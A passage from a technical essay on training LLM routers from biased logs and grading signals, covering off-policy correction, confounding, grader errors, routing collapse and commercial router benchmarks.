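where Ŷ is the estimated utility. This is the expected loss if the router picked at random according to its own probabilities, and it does change smoothly. It also gives more weight to expensive mistakes. If cost doesn't matter and the router gives Fast a 20% chance, it expects to lose 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 on a hard request but only 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 on an easy one. A classifier would treat those two mistakes as equally bad.

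The estimates depend on three assumptions. One request's outcome must not depend on which models answered other requests. Among requests with the same recorded features, the choice of model must be unrelated to how well each model would have done (ignorability). Every model must also have had some chance of answering every kind of request (overlap, also called support).

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested the method on two public benchmarks, RouterBench (11 models) and SPROUT (13 models and 44,241 prompts). Both contain every model's answer to each prompt, so the researchers simulated a log by keeping one answer per prompt and hiding the others. The table shows average utility over ten runs. When λ is 0, utility is accuracy in per cent.

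| Training method | SPROUT, λ = 0 | SPROUT, λ = 1,000 | RouterBench, λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers visible | 86.0 | 58.8 | 52.4 |
| Ignores the bias | 66.9 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| Direct method | 83.3 | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| Predicts doubly robust estimates | 83.5 | 54.6 | 49.4 |
| Regret, as a classifier | 84.2 | 54.9 | 51.1 |
| Regret, with probabilities | 85.0 | 57.0 | 47.6 |

On SPROUT with λ at 0, ignoring the bias did 18 points worse than the best method, which came within about one point of a router that saw every answer. But the ranking depends on the setting. On RouterBench with a high λ, the probability version did worse than the direct method and only slightly better than ignoring the bias.

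Weighting accounts for little of the improvement. The direct method, which uses no propensities, recovers more than 16 of the 18 points, and predicting doubly robust estimates adds only 0.2, which is within the variation between runs. The method that ignores the bias did much worse than the direct method, although with λ at 0 both pick the model with the highest predicted accuracy. Tsiourvas and colleagues don't explain why the two methods' predictions differed so much, so the 18 points may include differences in how they were trained.

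The simulated log was also unusual. Each model's chance of having its answer kept was proportional to e raised to the power of its accuracy on that prompt. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a model that would get the prompt right was at most 2.7 times as likely to appear as one that would get it wrong. With 13 models, each then had at least a 3% chance on every prompt, so overlap was guaranteed and no weight was extreme.

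But this procedure breaks the ignorability assumption, because the choice depended on whether the model would succeed on that prompt, which an embedding only partly reveals. A model that gets half of a group of similar prompts right would appear in the log to get a little over 70% right. The corrections may have worked anyway because the procedure inflates every model's success rate in roughly the same way and mostly preserves the models' order. A real router or user could favour one model in ways that change the order.

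### Learning from its own choices

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, avoid the old log altogether. Their router, BaRP, draws a model at random according to its current probabilities, sees the outcome for that model only, and updates itself straight away. The reward is

reward = w_q × quality − w_c × cost

where the two weights add up to 1 and cost is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the reward is above the average for the batch, BaRP raises the probability of making that choice again, and if it is below average, BaRP lowers it. A bonus for varied choices keeps it from settling on one model too early. Since the data comes from the router's own current choices, no old policy needs correcting for. Training uses many different pairs of weights, so an operator can later change the balance between quality and cost without retraining.

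On five tasks from its training, BaRP averaged 73.6%. GraphRouter, a router trained on every model's answers, averaged 65.4%, and always using GPT-4, the largest model available, averaged 70.9%. On three new tasks, BaRP averaged 66.1%, GraphRouter 52.5% and GPT-4 64.5%. BaRP cost half as much as GraphRouter across all eight tasks.

BaRP's lead over GPT-4 comes almost entirely from two sets of factual questions, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Without Natural Questions, BaRP and GPT-4 both average about 81% on the familiar tasks. BaRP differs from GraphRouter in both design and data, so comparing them doesn't show that training on fewer outcomes is an advantage.

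The experiment gave BaRP easier conditions than a real deployment would. Wei and colleagues replayed benchmark data and revealed only the chosen model's score, but they went through the training prompts 100 times. BaRP chose a model again on each pass, so it could get scores for several of the 11 models on the same prompt. In a real product, most requests come only once. A live version would also have to try weaker models on real users while it learned.

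An operator can combine the two approaches. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router that starts from a set of prompts with results from every model and then updates itself on partial feedback.

### Models that never got the request

Many routers are deterministic, meaning that the same request always goes to the same model. Propensities are then 1 for the chosen model and 0 for the rest, and overlap fails. Suppose the old router had sent every easy request to Fast and every hard one to Reasoner. The corrections would give these success rates for using one model for everything:

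| | True rate | Plain weighting | Self-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Fast | 0.675 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Always Reasoner | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

Plain weighting counts the missing half of the requests as failures, while self-normalised weighting treats the missing half as if it would have gone like the logged half. Both put Fast ahead. In *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) proved that plain weighting underestimates a new rule's average outcome by the amount the untried choices would contribute to that average. For Fast, that is half the requests times 0.40, or 0.20, however large the log is.

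The direction of the error depends on how the operator scores outcomes. If the log records a complaint as −1 and everything else as 0, plain weighting gives an untried model 0, the best possible score. Training could then favour that model even though the log contains no data on it.

Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies. The first forbids choices that the old router never made. This is safe, but it prevents the new router from learning that Fast handles some hard requests well. The second predicts the missing outcomes from similar cases, so it depends on those predictions being accurate. The third allows untried choices but limits how often the new router can make them. They found the third particularly effective and convenient.

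None of these remedies supplies the missing evidence. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) proposes collecting it by experimenting only with the choices that the old log doesn't cover. Each of those choices has to be tried more than a few times, because rarely tried choices again get very large weights.

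Router studies that simulate logs by choosing models uniformly at random can make off-policy correction look easier than it is. *RouterWorld* (2026) tests both that case and a more realistic one in which the router's earlier choices determine which outcomes it observes next.

### Reasons that the log doesn't record

A log can record a router's inputs, but usually not a user's reasons for choosing a model. A programmer may pick Reasoner because the last attempt failed in a way the programmer never described, or because a mistake would have serious consequences.

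Suppose that easy and hard requests look identical in the log, but users can tell them apart. They choose Reasoner for 80% of the hard requests and 20% of the easy ones. The log shows that they chose each model half the time, so every estimated propensity is 0.5 and weighting changes nothing. Fast's estimated success rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, which is again higher than Reasoner's, at 0.2 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.752. The doubly robust estimator doesn't help, because its predictor learns the same two averages from the same log.

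Statisticians call this hidden confounding. Unlike missing overlap, it doesn't show up in the data, because the estimated propensities look normal. Even a deterministic router can cause it. If the old router used the user's subscription plan and the new one receives only the text, the old router's choices will look random even though they weren't.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) says it is an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough to remove confounding in routing. It suggests methods that report a range of answers instead of one, based on how strong a hidden influence might be. If the range for Reasoner's gain includes zero, the operator can't settle the choice from the log.

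Weighting can leave most of the selection bias in place even when researchers know part of what drove the selection. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) examines how closely models' written reasoning matches the way they reach their answers. Looking only at correct answers made the reasoning seem more faithful than it was. The researchers knew the true rate, so they could measure how much of this bias weighting removed. Weighting by propensities based on the number of steps in each problem removed 23%, and a more flexible version removed 34%.

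The safest solution is for the operator to assign models at random to a small share of requests. If users chose the models in Cursor's training data, the size of that dataset would not remove the bias from their choices.

### Conversations and agents

The formulas so far treat each request as a separate event, but in a conversation an early answer affects what the user asks next, and an agent's first command affects what it finds later. Including the conversation so far in the request x accounts for earlier turns, but the estimate then covers only the next answer, not its effect on the rest of the conversation.

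To evaluate a whole conversation, the correction has to multiply the weights from every turn. Suppose the old router chose between Fast and Reasoner by tossing a coin at each turn, and the new rule always uses Reasoner. Only one in 1,024 ten-turn conversations would match the new rule, and each match would get a weight of 1,024. For a task with 50 steps, the chance of a match is about one in a quadrillion.

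Some evaluations assume that a model would do as well after taking over a task as it did when it worked alone. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) tested this assumption by stopping coding agents partway through a task, restoring the exact state of their files, and continuing with either the same model or a different one. Switching early from a larger to a smaller model changed about 90% of the later actions, compared with 23% when the larger model continued. In the other direction, the figures were 94% and 67%. The second figure was higher than 23% because the smaller model's behaviour varied a lot even without a switch.

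Gonuguntla then predicted the result of each switch from the new model's earlier solo run. Either the prediction or the real attempt was a success in five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. The two models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks, so this is weak evidence about how often such predictions would be wrong with strong models. The changes in the agents' actions are better established, and they mean that a log of uninterrupted runs contains little evidence about switching models midway.

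### When no weighting can succeed

Even with overlap, no hidden reasons and unlimited data, some user behaviour is beyond correction. Oosterhuis proved this for clicks in search, and the argument carries over to other yes-or-no signals. Inverse propensity weighting and the affine correction for trust bias both replace each signal with a number and then average the numbers. Let f(1) be the number for a positive signal, f(0) the number for its absence, and P the probability of a positive signal. The average is

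P × f(1) + (1 − P) × f(0) = f(0) + P × [f(1) − f(0)]

The average is a straight-line function of P, so for it to equal the true quality q, P must be a straight-line function of q. If P curves with q, no choice of f(0) and f(1) makes the average equal q at every level of quality.

Oosterhuis gives an example in which users look at every result and choose one, with each result's probability equal to its share of the total relevance. If the other results have a combined relevance of 0.01, a result with a relevance of 0.1 is chosen 91% of the time and one with a relevance of 0.9 is chosen 99% of the time, so a ninefold difference in relevance produces only a small difference in how often users choose the result. The cascade model, in contrast, allows correction, because a result's chance of being seen depends only on the results above it.

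In routing, the line is straight if users accept a fixed share of correct answers and a fixed share of wrong ones. It bends if they check less carefully when a model is usually right. Suppose they accept every correct answer and accept a wrong one with probability q, the model's success rate. Then

P = q + (1 − q) × q = 2q − q²

Models that are right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time would have acceptance rates of 75%, 91% and 99%. A straight-line correction that is accurate for the first and last would estimate the middle model's accuracy at 77% instead of 70%. An operator who knew the exact curve could average the signals first and then solve for the model's accuracy. Oosterhuis's proof doesn't rule this out, but learning the curve requires a set of answers that someone has checked for correctness.

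Even when the operator has the right model of user behaviour, the log may not contain enough information to determine the answer. In another of Oosterhuis's examples, two results appear only in the third and fourth positions of a ranking. The clicks show that one is twice as relevant as the other but not how relevant either is, because nobody knows how many users look that far down. A similar problem would arise if a product offered free users only models A and B and paying users only C and D. If the two groups react differently to the same quality, the operator can use the log to compare A with B and C with D, but not A with C.

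### A correct estimate of the wrong target

Suppose that all the assumptions hold in the first example, but the log now records only whether the user stayed with the model, not whether the answer was correct. Users stay after every correct answer. After a wrong answer, they stay with Fast 80% of the time, because its mistakes read smoothly and arrive immediately, but with Reasoner only 20% of the time, because it kept them waiting. On hard requests, the true rates of staying are 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.8 = 0.88 for Fast and 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.76 for Reasoner.

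Inverse propensity weighting recovers both figures, and a router trained on them sends the hard requests to Fast, which gets 60% of them wrong. The correction works as intended, because users would in fact stay with Fast more often. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about automatic judges that favour long answers, where adding judged examples makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. Correcting the training target requires evidence from outside the biased signal, such as the gold-standard labels in *Meta-Router* (2025).

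Khosravi and Huo measured the two errors separately on KuaiRand, a log of recommended videos that contains both clicks and likes. They used groups of videos in place of models, treated clicks as the recorded signal, and treated likes as what the operator wanted. Choices based on the raw log earned 1.76 fewer likes per thousand recommendations than the best possible choices. After a perfect correction for which users had seen which videos, the gap was 2.01. The increase could be chance, but they attribute it to two biases that had partly cancelled out until the correction removed one. When they used likes as the recorded signal too, the same correction reduced the gap to zero.

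## Is measured correctness a better target?

Grading the answers can reveal mistakes that users miss. A correctness proxy, such as an answer key or a test suite, doesn't depend on users' patience, the tone they like or what they notice. Operators can also avoid partial feedback by running every model on the same graded questions. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 router on both measured correctness and user signals, while much published routing research uses only measured correctness.

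### Three ways to grade an answer

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) used all three common methods in *LLM Router*. For multiple-choice questions, a program extracted each model's choice and compared it with an answer key. For programming problems, it ran the code against tests. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, GPT-4o judged whether each answer was right. Every method labelled each model's answer to each question as right or wrong.

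Each method also makes its own mistakes. An answer key gives no credit for a right answer in an unexpected format, and full credit for a lucky guess. Tests catch only the faults their author thought of. A grading model can assess almost any answer, but its verdict depends on its instructions. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) reports that switching a grading model's instructions from strict to lenient changed 32 of 114 verdicts on answers that two models had both supposedly got wrong.

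Lucky guesses do more damage when many models take the same test. If nine models guess independently on a question with four options, the probability that at least one is right is

1 − 0.75⁹ ≈ 0.92

When a model gets a question right by luck, the data can make it look as if a good enough router would have picked that model, although nothing in the question points to it. In the routing test set used in *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, 79% of the questions were multiple choice, and 95% had labels from a single run of each model.

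A label may change on a second run. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions from each of three tests and had six models answer each question 25 times, with five runs for each of five wordings. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best model changed from sample to sample for 97% of the questions. Some change is almost inevitable with so many samples and several models of similar ability. More informatively, on the reading test, a label based on one sample disagreed with the label based on all 25 for 47% of the questions.

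### Requests without an answer key

Most ChatGPT messages ask for practical guidance, help with writing, or information, and only a few per cent concern programming. There is no answer key for whether a letter to a landlord strikes the right tone. A grading model can score the letter, but the router then learns to favour whatever that model scores highly. Even when a question has a factual answer, operators need to know it already to grade a response, so they rely heavily on published benchmarks. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidier than real work, which is one reason Cursor prefers live tests.

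A router trained on measured correctness learns only from requests that can be graded, which aren't representative of its traffic. Inverse propensity weighting can't correct for this, because requests that nobody can grade have no chance of entering the data. The router has to extrapolate to them from the gradable ones.

In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) tested how well routers handle kinds of task they weren't trained on. They divided two routing benchmarks into families of tasks, such as school mathematics or common-sense questions, and left out one family at a time during training. One common router design finds the 100 training prompts closest in meaning to a new request and picks the model that did best on them. On the left-out families, its average utility was 0.6615 on RouterBench and 0.7529 on SPROUT. Always using the best single model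 gave 0.6618 and 0.7575, so the router gave no benefit.

Most of the 100 similar prompts came from a single other family, which was seldom the best predictor of the models' performance. Torti and colleagues improved the results to 0.7007 and 0.7731 by comparing prompts through the internal state of a small language model instead of a standard embedding. Better representations help, but every hidden family also consisted of gradable questions. Requests for advice or help writing letters may be further from the training data than those questions were.

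### Grading errors and cut-off answers

*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, May 2026) examines what happens when the grader is wrong. Four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model answered 51,689 questions from six public collections. A grading model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points, and only a 2 counted as solving the question. Two of the collections, MMLU (many school and university subjects) and MedQA (medicine), also had answer keys. The table compares grading by the model with grading by answer key.

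| Test and model | Solved, according to the grading model | Right, according to the answer key |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, smallest model | 42.4% | 53.2% |
| MMLU, largest model | 58.3% | 82.1% |
| MedQA, smallest model | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| MedQA, largest model | 88.8% | 83.3% |

A router needs an estimate of how much the larger model improves the answer. The grading model's scores understated this improvement on MMLU (15.9 points, compared with 28.9 using the answer key) and overstated it on MedQA (50.7 points, compared with 40.4).

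Part of the problem was that Garg and Sagtani limited answers to 256 tokens on MMLU and 512 on MedQA, and 65% and 57% of answers, respectively, reached the limit. The grading model usually gave a cut-off answer a score of 0 or 1, even if it had already identified the right option. On MedQA, the larger models also got full marks for wrong answers written in confident, well-organised medical prose.

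These errors made solvable questions look unsolvable. The grading model marked all four models wrong on 20.5% of the MMLU questions. By the answer key, the largest model got only 17.9% wrong among the questions where a program could read its choice, so the share that all four failed was probably lower still. DeepSeek V3 solved 46.7% of the MMLU questions in a sample of those labelled unsolvable. Some of the questions it solved may really have been too hard for the Gemma models, but an operator who trusted the labels would see no reason to try a better model on any of them.

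An operator can correct for a grader's average errors by having people check a small sample, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) treats as a classic measurement-error problem. The calculation is the same affine correction used for trust bias in search. The operator subtracts the share of wrong answers that the grader passes from the grader's overall pass rate, then divides the result by the difference between the shares of right and wrong answers it passes.

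The same two shares can be used to correct every model's score only if the grader's error rates are the same for every model. The MMLU figures fit that assumption well, since a grader that passed about 68% of right answers and 13% of wrong ones would reproduce all four models' scores to within a point. The MedQA figures can't fit it, because the gap between two models grew, and with a divisor of at most 1, equal error rates can only shrink that gap. To correct the MedQA scores, people would have to check a separate sample for each model.

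### Routers that settle on one model

Garg and Sagtani also trained three routers to predict the cheapest model that would earn full marks. In 79.3% of the training labels, this was the smallest model, and all three routers learned to pick it almost every time. One router sent the smallest model a question about which supplement a five-day-old breastfed boy needed. The model answered "Rickets", the disease the supplement prevents, while the two largest models answered correctly.

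The paper reports 54.1% for the router on MMLU and 39.2% on MedQA, against ceilings of about 82% and 83%. The ceilings are the largest model's accuracy against the answer key, but the router's figures appear to be how often it picked the model named in the label. Always using the smallest model would score 53.2% and 42.9% against the answer key, still about 29 and 40 points below the ceilings.

Grading errors were probably not the main cause. The routers gave the same result when Garg and Sagtani replaced the features of each request with random numbers, and again when they shuffled the labels. The routers had learned only that one label was much more common than the others. They had trained on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, so the errors on MMLU and MedQA did not affect their training, although similar errors on Alpaca may have made its labels more lopsided. When Garg and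 Sagtani gave rare labels more weight, the router used all four models, but it matched only 41.6% of the labels.

Other routers end up choosing the most expensive model, a fault that Lai and Ye (2026) named routing collapse in *When Routing Collapses*. They gave routers a spending limit per request and had them pick the model within that limit that had the highest predicted score. On RouterBench, the share of requests going to GPT-4 approached 100% as the limit rose. A perfect router would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of them, because cheaper models often did just as well. The two best models were tied on 94.9% of the questions.

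Lai and Ye first blamed these ties, since a tiny error in a predicted score can change which tied model comes first. But errors that favoured no model would spread the requests among the tied models. A revised version of the paper, *When LLM Routers Overpay*, adds a second condition, a persistent preference for expensive models. Suppose a cheap model and an expensive one would both get a question right. The router predicts 0.90 for the cheap model and 0.92 for the expensive one, because the expensive one does better on average. If both are within the limit, price no longer matters, and the router picks the expensive model even though it has no advantage on this question. A router that subtracts λ times the cost from each predicted score would rarely choose a much more expensive model for a difference of 0.02.

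The revised paper's router, EquiRouter, learns to rank the models and to prefer the cheaper of two that do equally well. On RouterBench it matched the strongest model's accuracy at 89% of the cost of always using that model, while the best competing router did so at 98%. A perfect router could still save far more.

The preference for strong models is widespread. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that the routers mostly learned which models are good on average. The best routers were 10.6 to 29.4 points less accurate than a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. Questions that few models could answer were a minority on every benchmark, but they accounted for 53% to 81% of the gap. On one benchmark, accuracy rose by only 1.24 points when the training data was increased from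 23,000 questions to 302,000 and a larger text encoder was used and fine-tuned.

Unstable labels explain little of this gap. When Lu and colleagues replaced single runs with the majority result of ten, the perfect router's accuracy fell only from 82.7% to 81.7%. A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still be marked correct, so some of the gap may be impossible for any router to close.

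A router can predict success accurately and still be of little use. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) gives an example in which a cheap model is right 90% of the time, an expensive one is right 99% of the time, and the router can't distinguish between requests. It correctly predicts a 90% chance of success for the cheap model on every request, but can't identify the requests that model will get wrong. To reach 98% accuracy, it has to send 89% of requests to the expensive model. Even if the expensive model costs 25 times as much, this saves only about 11% compared with always using it.

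### Commercial routers against a random mix

A fair test of a router is whether it beats random choice between the models at the same price. Suppose one model costs $10 per thousand requests and gets 80% right, and another costs $110 and gets 84% right. Tossing a coin for each request costs $60 per thousand on average and gets 82% right. A router that spends $60 on the same two models has to beat 82% to show that it has learned anything useful about the requests.

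Wang, White and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, applied this test to six commercial routers in 14 settings, using 800 questions on subjects from trivia and mathematics to programming and office work. After testing 26 models, they built the random mix from Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was strong for its price, and Claude Opus 5, the most accurate. The table shows each router's accuracy minus that of the random mix at equal cost.

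| Router | How it chooses a model | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter (6 settings) | Popularity among its users for similar tasks over the past week | −2.0 to −8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure (2) | Predicted result for the request | −2.2 and −8.4 |
| Not Diamond (2) | Predicted performance and cost | −4.1 and −8.8 |
| vLLM Semantic Router (1) | Most accurate model in each category | −1.0 |
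| Nadir (2) | Two or three tiers, by cost and predicted performance | −1.4 and −1.8 |
| Orca (1) | Learns from live traffic | −10.5 |

None of the routers beat the random mix. Only the vLLM router came within the margin of error of it, and that router had the benefit of the researchers' own training data.

The comparison put some routers at a disadvantage. Gemini 3.7 Flash came out less than two weeks before the test, and several routers didn't offer it yet. When Wang and colleagues limited the random mix to models each router could have used, five settings matched it within the margin of error and nine still did worse. The researchers also chose their pair already knowing how all 26 models had performed. The routers saw only the text of single requests in English, although some of the tasks involved tools. Some routers also don't aim for the best balance of accuracy and cost. The vLLM router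 ignores cost, and OpenRouter follows popularity.

OpenRouter is the only one of the six that openly copies its users' model choices. Its results fell within the range of the others, so this test provides no evidence that copying those choices did more harm than predicting quality.

A router can do worse than random choice because it uses the wrong models or because it assigns requests badly, and Wang and colleagues found both faults. Most of the routers spread requests over models that were neither the cheapest nor the best for their price. They also tended to send nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, even when the questions varied widely in difficulty. The researchers scored how closely the strength of the chosen model matched the difficulty of the request, from −1 to 1, where 1 means that harder requests always go to stronger models, and no router scored above 0.20.

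### Why the hardest requests stay with the cheap model

The usual objective gives a router little reason to send the hardest requests to the strongest model. Wang and colleagues show this with the Rasch model, a simple version of the school-testing theory behind IRT-Router. The probability of a right answer depends only on the difference between the model's ability, θ (theta), and the request's difficulty, d:

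P(right) = σ(θ − d) = 1 / (1 + e^(d − θ))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. The gain from using a reasoning model R instead of a fast model F is

G(d) = σ(θR − d) − σ(θF − d)

The curve σ is steepest at 50% and flattens equally on both sides. As d rises, both models do worse, and the gain grows for as long as the fast model's chances fall more quickly than the reasoning model's. It peaks when both fall at the same rate, which happens when d is equally far from the two abilities:

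d = (θR + θF) / 2

The gain shrinks towards zero at either extreme, because both models succeed or both fail. The table shows this for a fast model with an ability of 0 and a reasoning model with an ability of 2.

| Difficulty | Fast model is right | Reasoning model is right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 95% | 99% | 0.04 |
| −1 | 73% | 95% | 0.22 |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 0.46 |
| 3 | 5% | 27% | 0.22 |
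| 5 | 1% | 5% | 0.04 |

With the costs from the earlier invented example and λ at 0.02, the router uses the reasoning model only when the gain exceeds 0.18. It therefore uses the reasoning model for the three middle rows and the fast model for the easiest and the hardest. The data from Wang and colleagues shows the same pattern. Giving the strong model the second-hardest fifth of the questions raised accuracy by 6.3 points more than giving it the hardest fifth.

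This neglect comes from the objective, not from user signals. The derivation doesn't use clicks, complaints or preferences, and a router that knew every model's true chance of success would make the same choices. Perfect labels and perfect off-policy correction therefore wouldn't fix it.

Cost makes the effect stronger, because hard questions tend to need long answers and operators pay by the token. If a question of difficulty 3 needs an answer long enough that the reasoning model costs 20 units more than the fast one, the required gain rises to 0.40 and the question stays with the fast model. In one of the study's comparisons, giving the strong model the 20% of questions with the shortest answers was only 1.6 points less accurate than giving it the hardest 20%, and cost 1.5% as much. A router can therefore score well by using the strong model where it is cheapest. Five of the 14 commercial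 settings tended to send questions with longer answers to cheaper models.

### Is it worth sending them to a stronger model?

If only right answers count, sending the hardest requests to the strongest model can waste money. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with a much weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and gave Opus the hardest questions first, ranked by true difficulty. At equal cost, this was 1.9 to 6.4 points less accurate than randomly mixing the two models, because many of the hardest questions had long, expensive answers. This is also misallocation, because the stronger model adds no correct answers on requests that both models will fail.

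The researchers still argue that users would want the more capable model to try, and would choose it themselves if they knew a weaker one had answered. They present this as a judgement that readers may reject. The argument is more convincing for tasks where a partial answer is useful, since under right-or-wrong labels a nearly finished proof and a nonsensical one are both simply marked wrong.

With two well-chosen models, it may hardly matter which one handles a request. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Wang and colleagues built a router for this pair that sent harder questions to Opus more often, but it was no more accurate than a random mix of the two. Even perfect knowledge of difficulty made no clear difference, and adding more models gained at most 1 point. An operator who can accept slightly lower accuracy could use Flash for everything.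 But these results come from benchmarks, and the two models can differ much more on particular requests than they do on average.

Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme case. A cheap model answers 99% of requests correctly, and the 1% it gets wrong are all the questions about one type of drug interaction. An expensive model gets everything right. If the router's target is 99% of the expensive model's accuracy, it can meet that target exactly by sending every request to the cheap model, but everyone who asks about that type of interaction will get a wrong answer.

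An operator can allow for such cases by giving each request a value v(x), the importance of getting it right, and using the reasoning model when

v(x) × [q(x, R) − q(x, F)] > λ × [c(x, R) − c(x, F)]

At a difficulty of 5, the gain of 0.04 is normally too small to justify the cost. If a right answer is worth five times as much as usual, the weighted gain is 0.20, which exceeds the required 0.18. An answer key doesn't include how much a right answer is worth, so someone has to decide. Elbakoury and colleagues suggest setting a minimum quality for each important group of requests, or always sending certain groups to the strongest model. The first method requires measuring quality within each group, and both require the operator to know in advance which groups need protection.

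## Do user signals send hard questions to the weaker model?

Users who ask a hard question see immediately how long the answer takes, but they may learn much later, or never, that it is wrong. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, about a quarter of participants noticed a 2-second delay, two-thirds noticed a 9-second delay, and four-fifths noticed a 20-second delay. People notice errors much less reliably. Training a router on users' reactions may therefore capture all of a reasoning model's slowness but only part of its advantage in accuracy.

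### Noticing and waiting

In the earlier example, Fast is right on 40% of hard requests and Reasoner on 70%. Suppose the log counts an answer as a success unless the user reacts badly to it. If q is the share of right answers and n is the share of errors that users notice in time to react, then

recorded success = 1 − n × (1 − q)

If users notice 30% of errors (n = 0.3), Fast scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82 and Reasoner scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. Reasoner's lead shrinks from 0.30 to 0.09 because the formula multiplies any difference in accuracy by n.

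Now suppose that 12% of users also give up waiting for Reasoner, and that the log counts these cases as failures. Reasoner's score falls to 0.91 × 0.88 = 0.80, and a router trained on the log sends the hard requests to Fast. But Reasoner would still give a right answer to 62% of the people who asked (0.88 × 0.70), compared with 40% for Fast.

Let w be the share of users who give up. The two scores are equal when

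w = n × (qR − qF) / [1 − n × (1 − qR)]

where qF and qR are the two models' true success rates. If more users than this give up, Fast comes out ahead.

| Errors noticed | Fast's score | Reasoner's score if nobody gives up | Share giving up that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 3% |
| 30% | 0.82 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.85 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.79 | 27% |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 43% |

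In the last row users notice every error, so the router chooses Fast only if more than 43% of users abandon Reasoner. Above that share, Fast gives more people a right answer, so the router is right to choose it. The router chooses wrongly when the share is below 43% but above the figure in the relevant row. That range widens as users notice fewer errors.

A cost term can produce the same mistake even if nobody minds waiting, as with the tax questions and Cursor's Compass. With the costs and the λ of 0.02 used earlier, the router picks Reasoner only for a gain of more than 0.18. Reasoner's true gain is 0.30, but the router doesn't pick it because the recorded gain is only 0.09. Users would have to notice more than 60% of errors before the router chose Reasoner. The operator could lower λ to compensate, but no single λ would suit groups of users who notice errors at different rates. A cost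 objective neglects the very hardest requests even with perfect labels, but on the requests in this example, Reasoner would add 30 right answers in every hundred.

Reasoner's score also depends on how the operator counts impatience. It stays at 0.91 if the log leaves out requests that users abandoned before the answer arrived. ChatGPT has had an "Answer now" button, which The Decoder describes as cutting off the model's thinking to get an immediate response. An operator could treat each press as evidence against the reasoning model, as a sign that the question was easy, or as neither.

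### How often do people notice a wrong answer?

Even experts who are checking for errors miss many of them. *EduPanel* (2026) tested a system in which three AI agents rate teaching videos. The researchers planted errors in some of the system's outputs and asked experts how far they agreed with each output. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They rarely revised their own ratings, even though they often recognised a faulty output.

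False alarms shrink the stronger model's lead further, because they occur on right answers, and the stronger model gives more of those. With the experts' rates, the difference between Fast and Reasoner would be (0.44 − 0.10) × 0.30, or about 0.10, and the order would reverse if 13% of users gave up. Rating a video is partly a matter of judgement, so people may catch more errors in factual answers, but most users of a chat assistant aren't looking for errors.

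How well an answer reads also affects whether users notice its errors. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators became worse at recognising errors as the answers became more plausible and fluent. If a stronger model's mistakes are smaller and more plausible, users will notice fewer of them, and its recorded score will rise. Suppose users notice 30% of Fast's errors but only 15% of Reasoner's. Reasoner's score is then 0.955 instead of 0.91, and 14% of users, rather than 10%, would have to give up for Fast to overtake it. Users may instead notice more of the reasoning model's errors if it sets out steps they can check. But they would have to notice Reasoner's errors at more than twice the rate of Fast's for Fast to score higher without anyone giving up.

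In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One participant instead judged by whether the wording seemed "weird". Participants said errors often occurred on highly specific or technical topics, which are also the topics most people know least about. These are recollections, so they leave out errors the participants never discovered.

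*The Decision to Verify* (2026) measured accuracy directly by giving people a chatbot's answer and recording whether they then answered correctly. People who trusted the chatbot more did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong. Scepticism and digital literacy helped when it was wrong. Trusting users therefore provide a poor signal for routing, because they tend to accept an answer whichever model wrote it.

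How soon users notice a mistake also depends on the type of task. A programmer may see the code crash within minutes, but someone who gets a wrong legal or medical answer may not notice until months later, after the operator has labelled the answer a success.

### What does waiting change?

The best evidence on delay comes from *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), an analysis of real conversations on Compar:IA, the French comparison site. Slow answers are usually long or respond to difficult questions, so simply comparing them with fast ones would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead measured how long each answer took relative to what was normal for that model and that amount of text. They also used days when a model was slow for everyone, because congestion at its provider has little to do with what a particular visitor asked.

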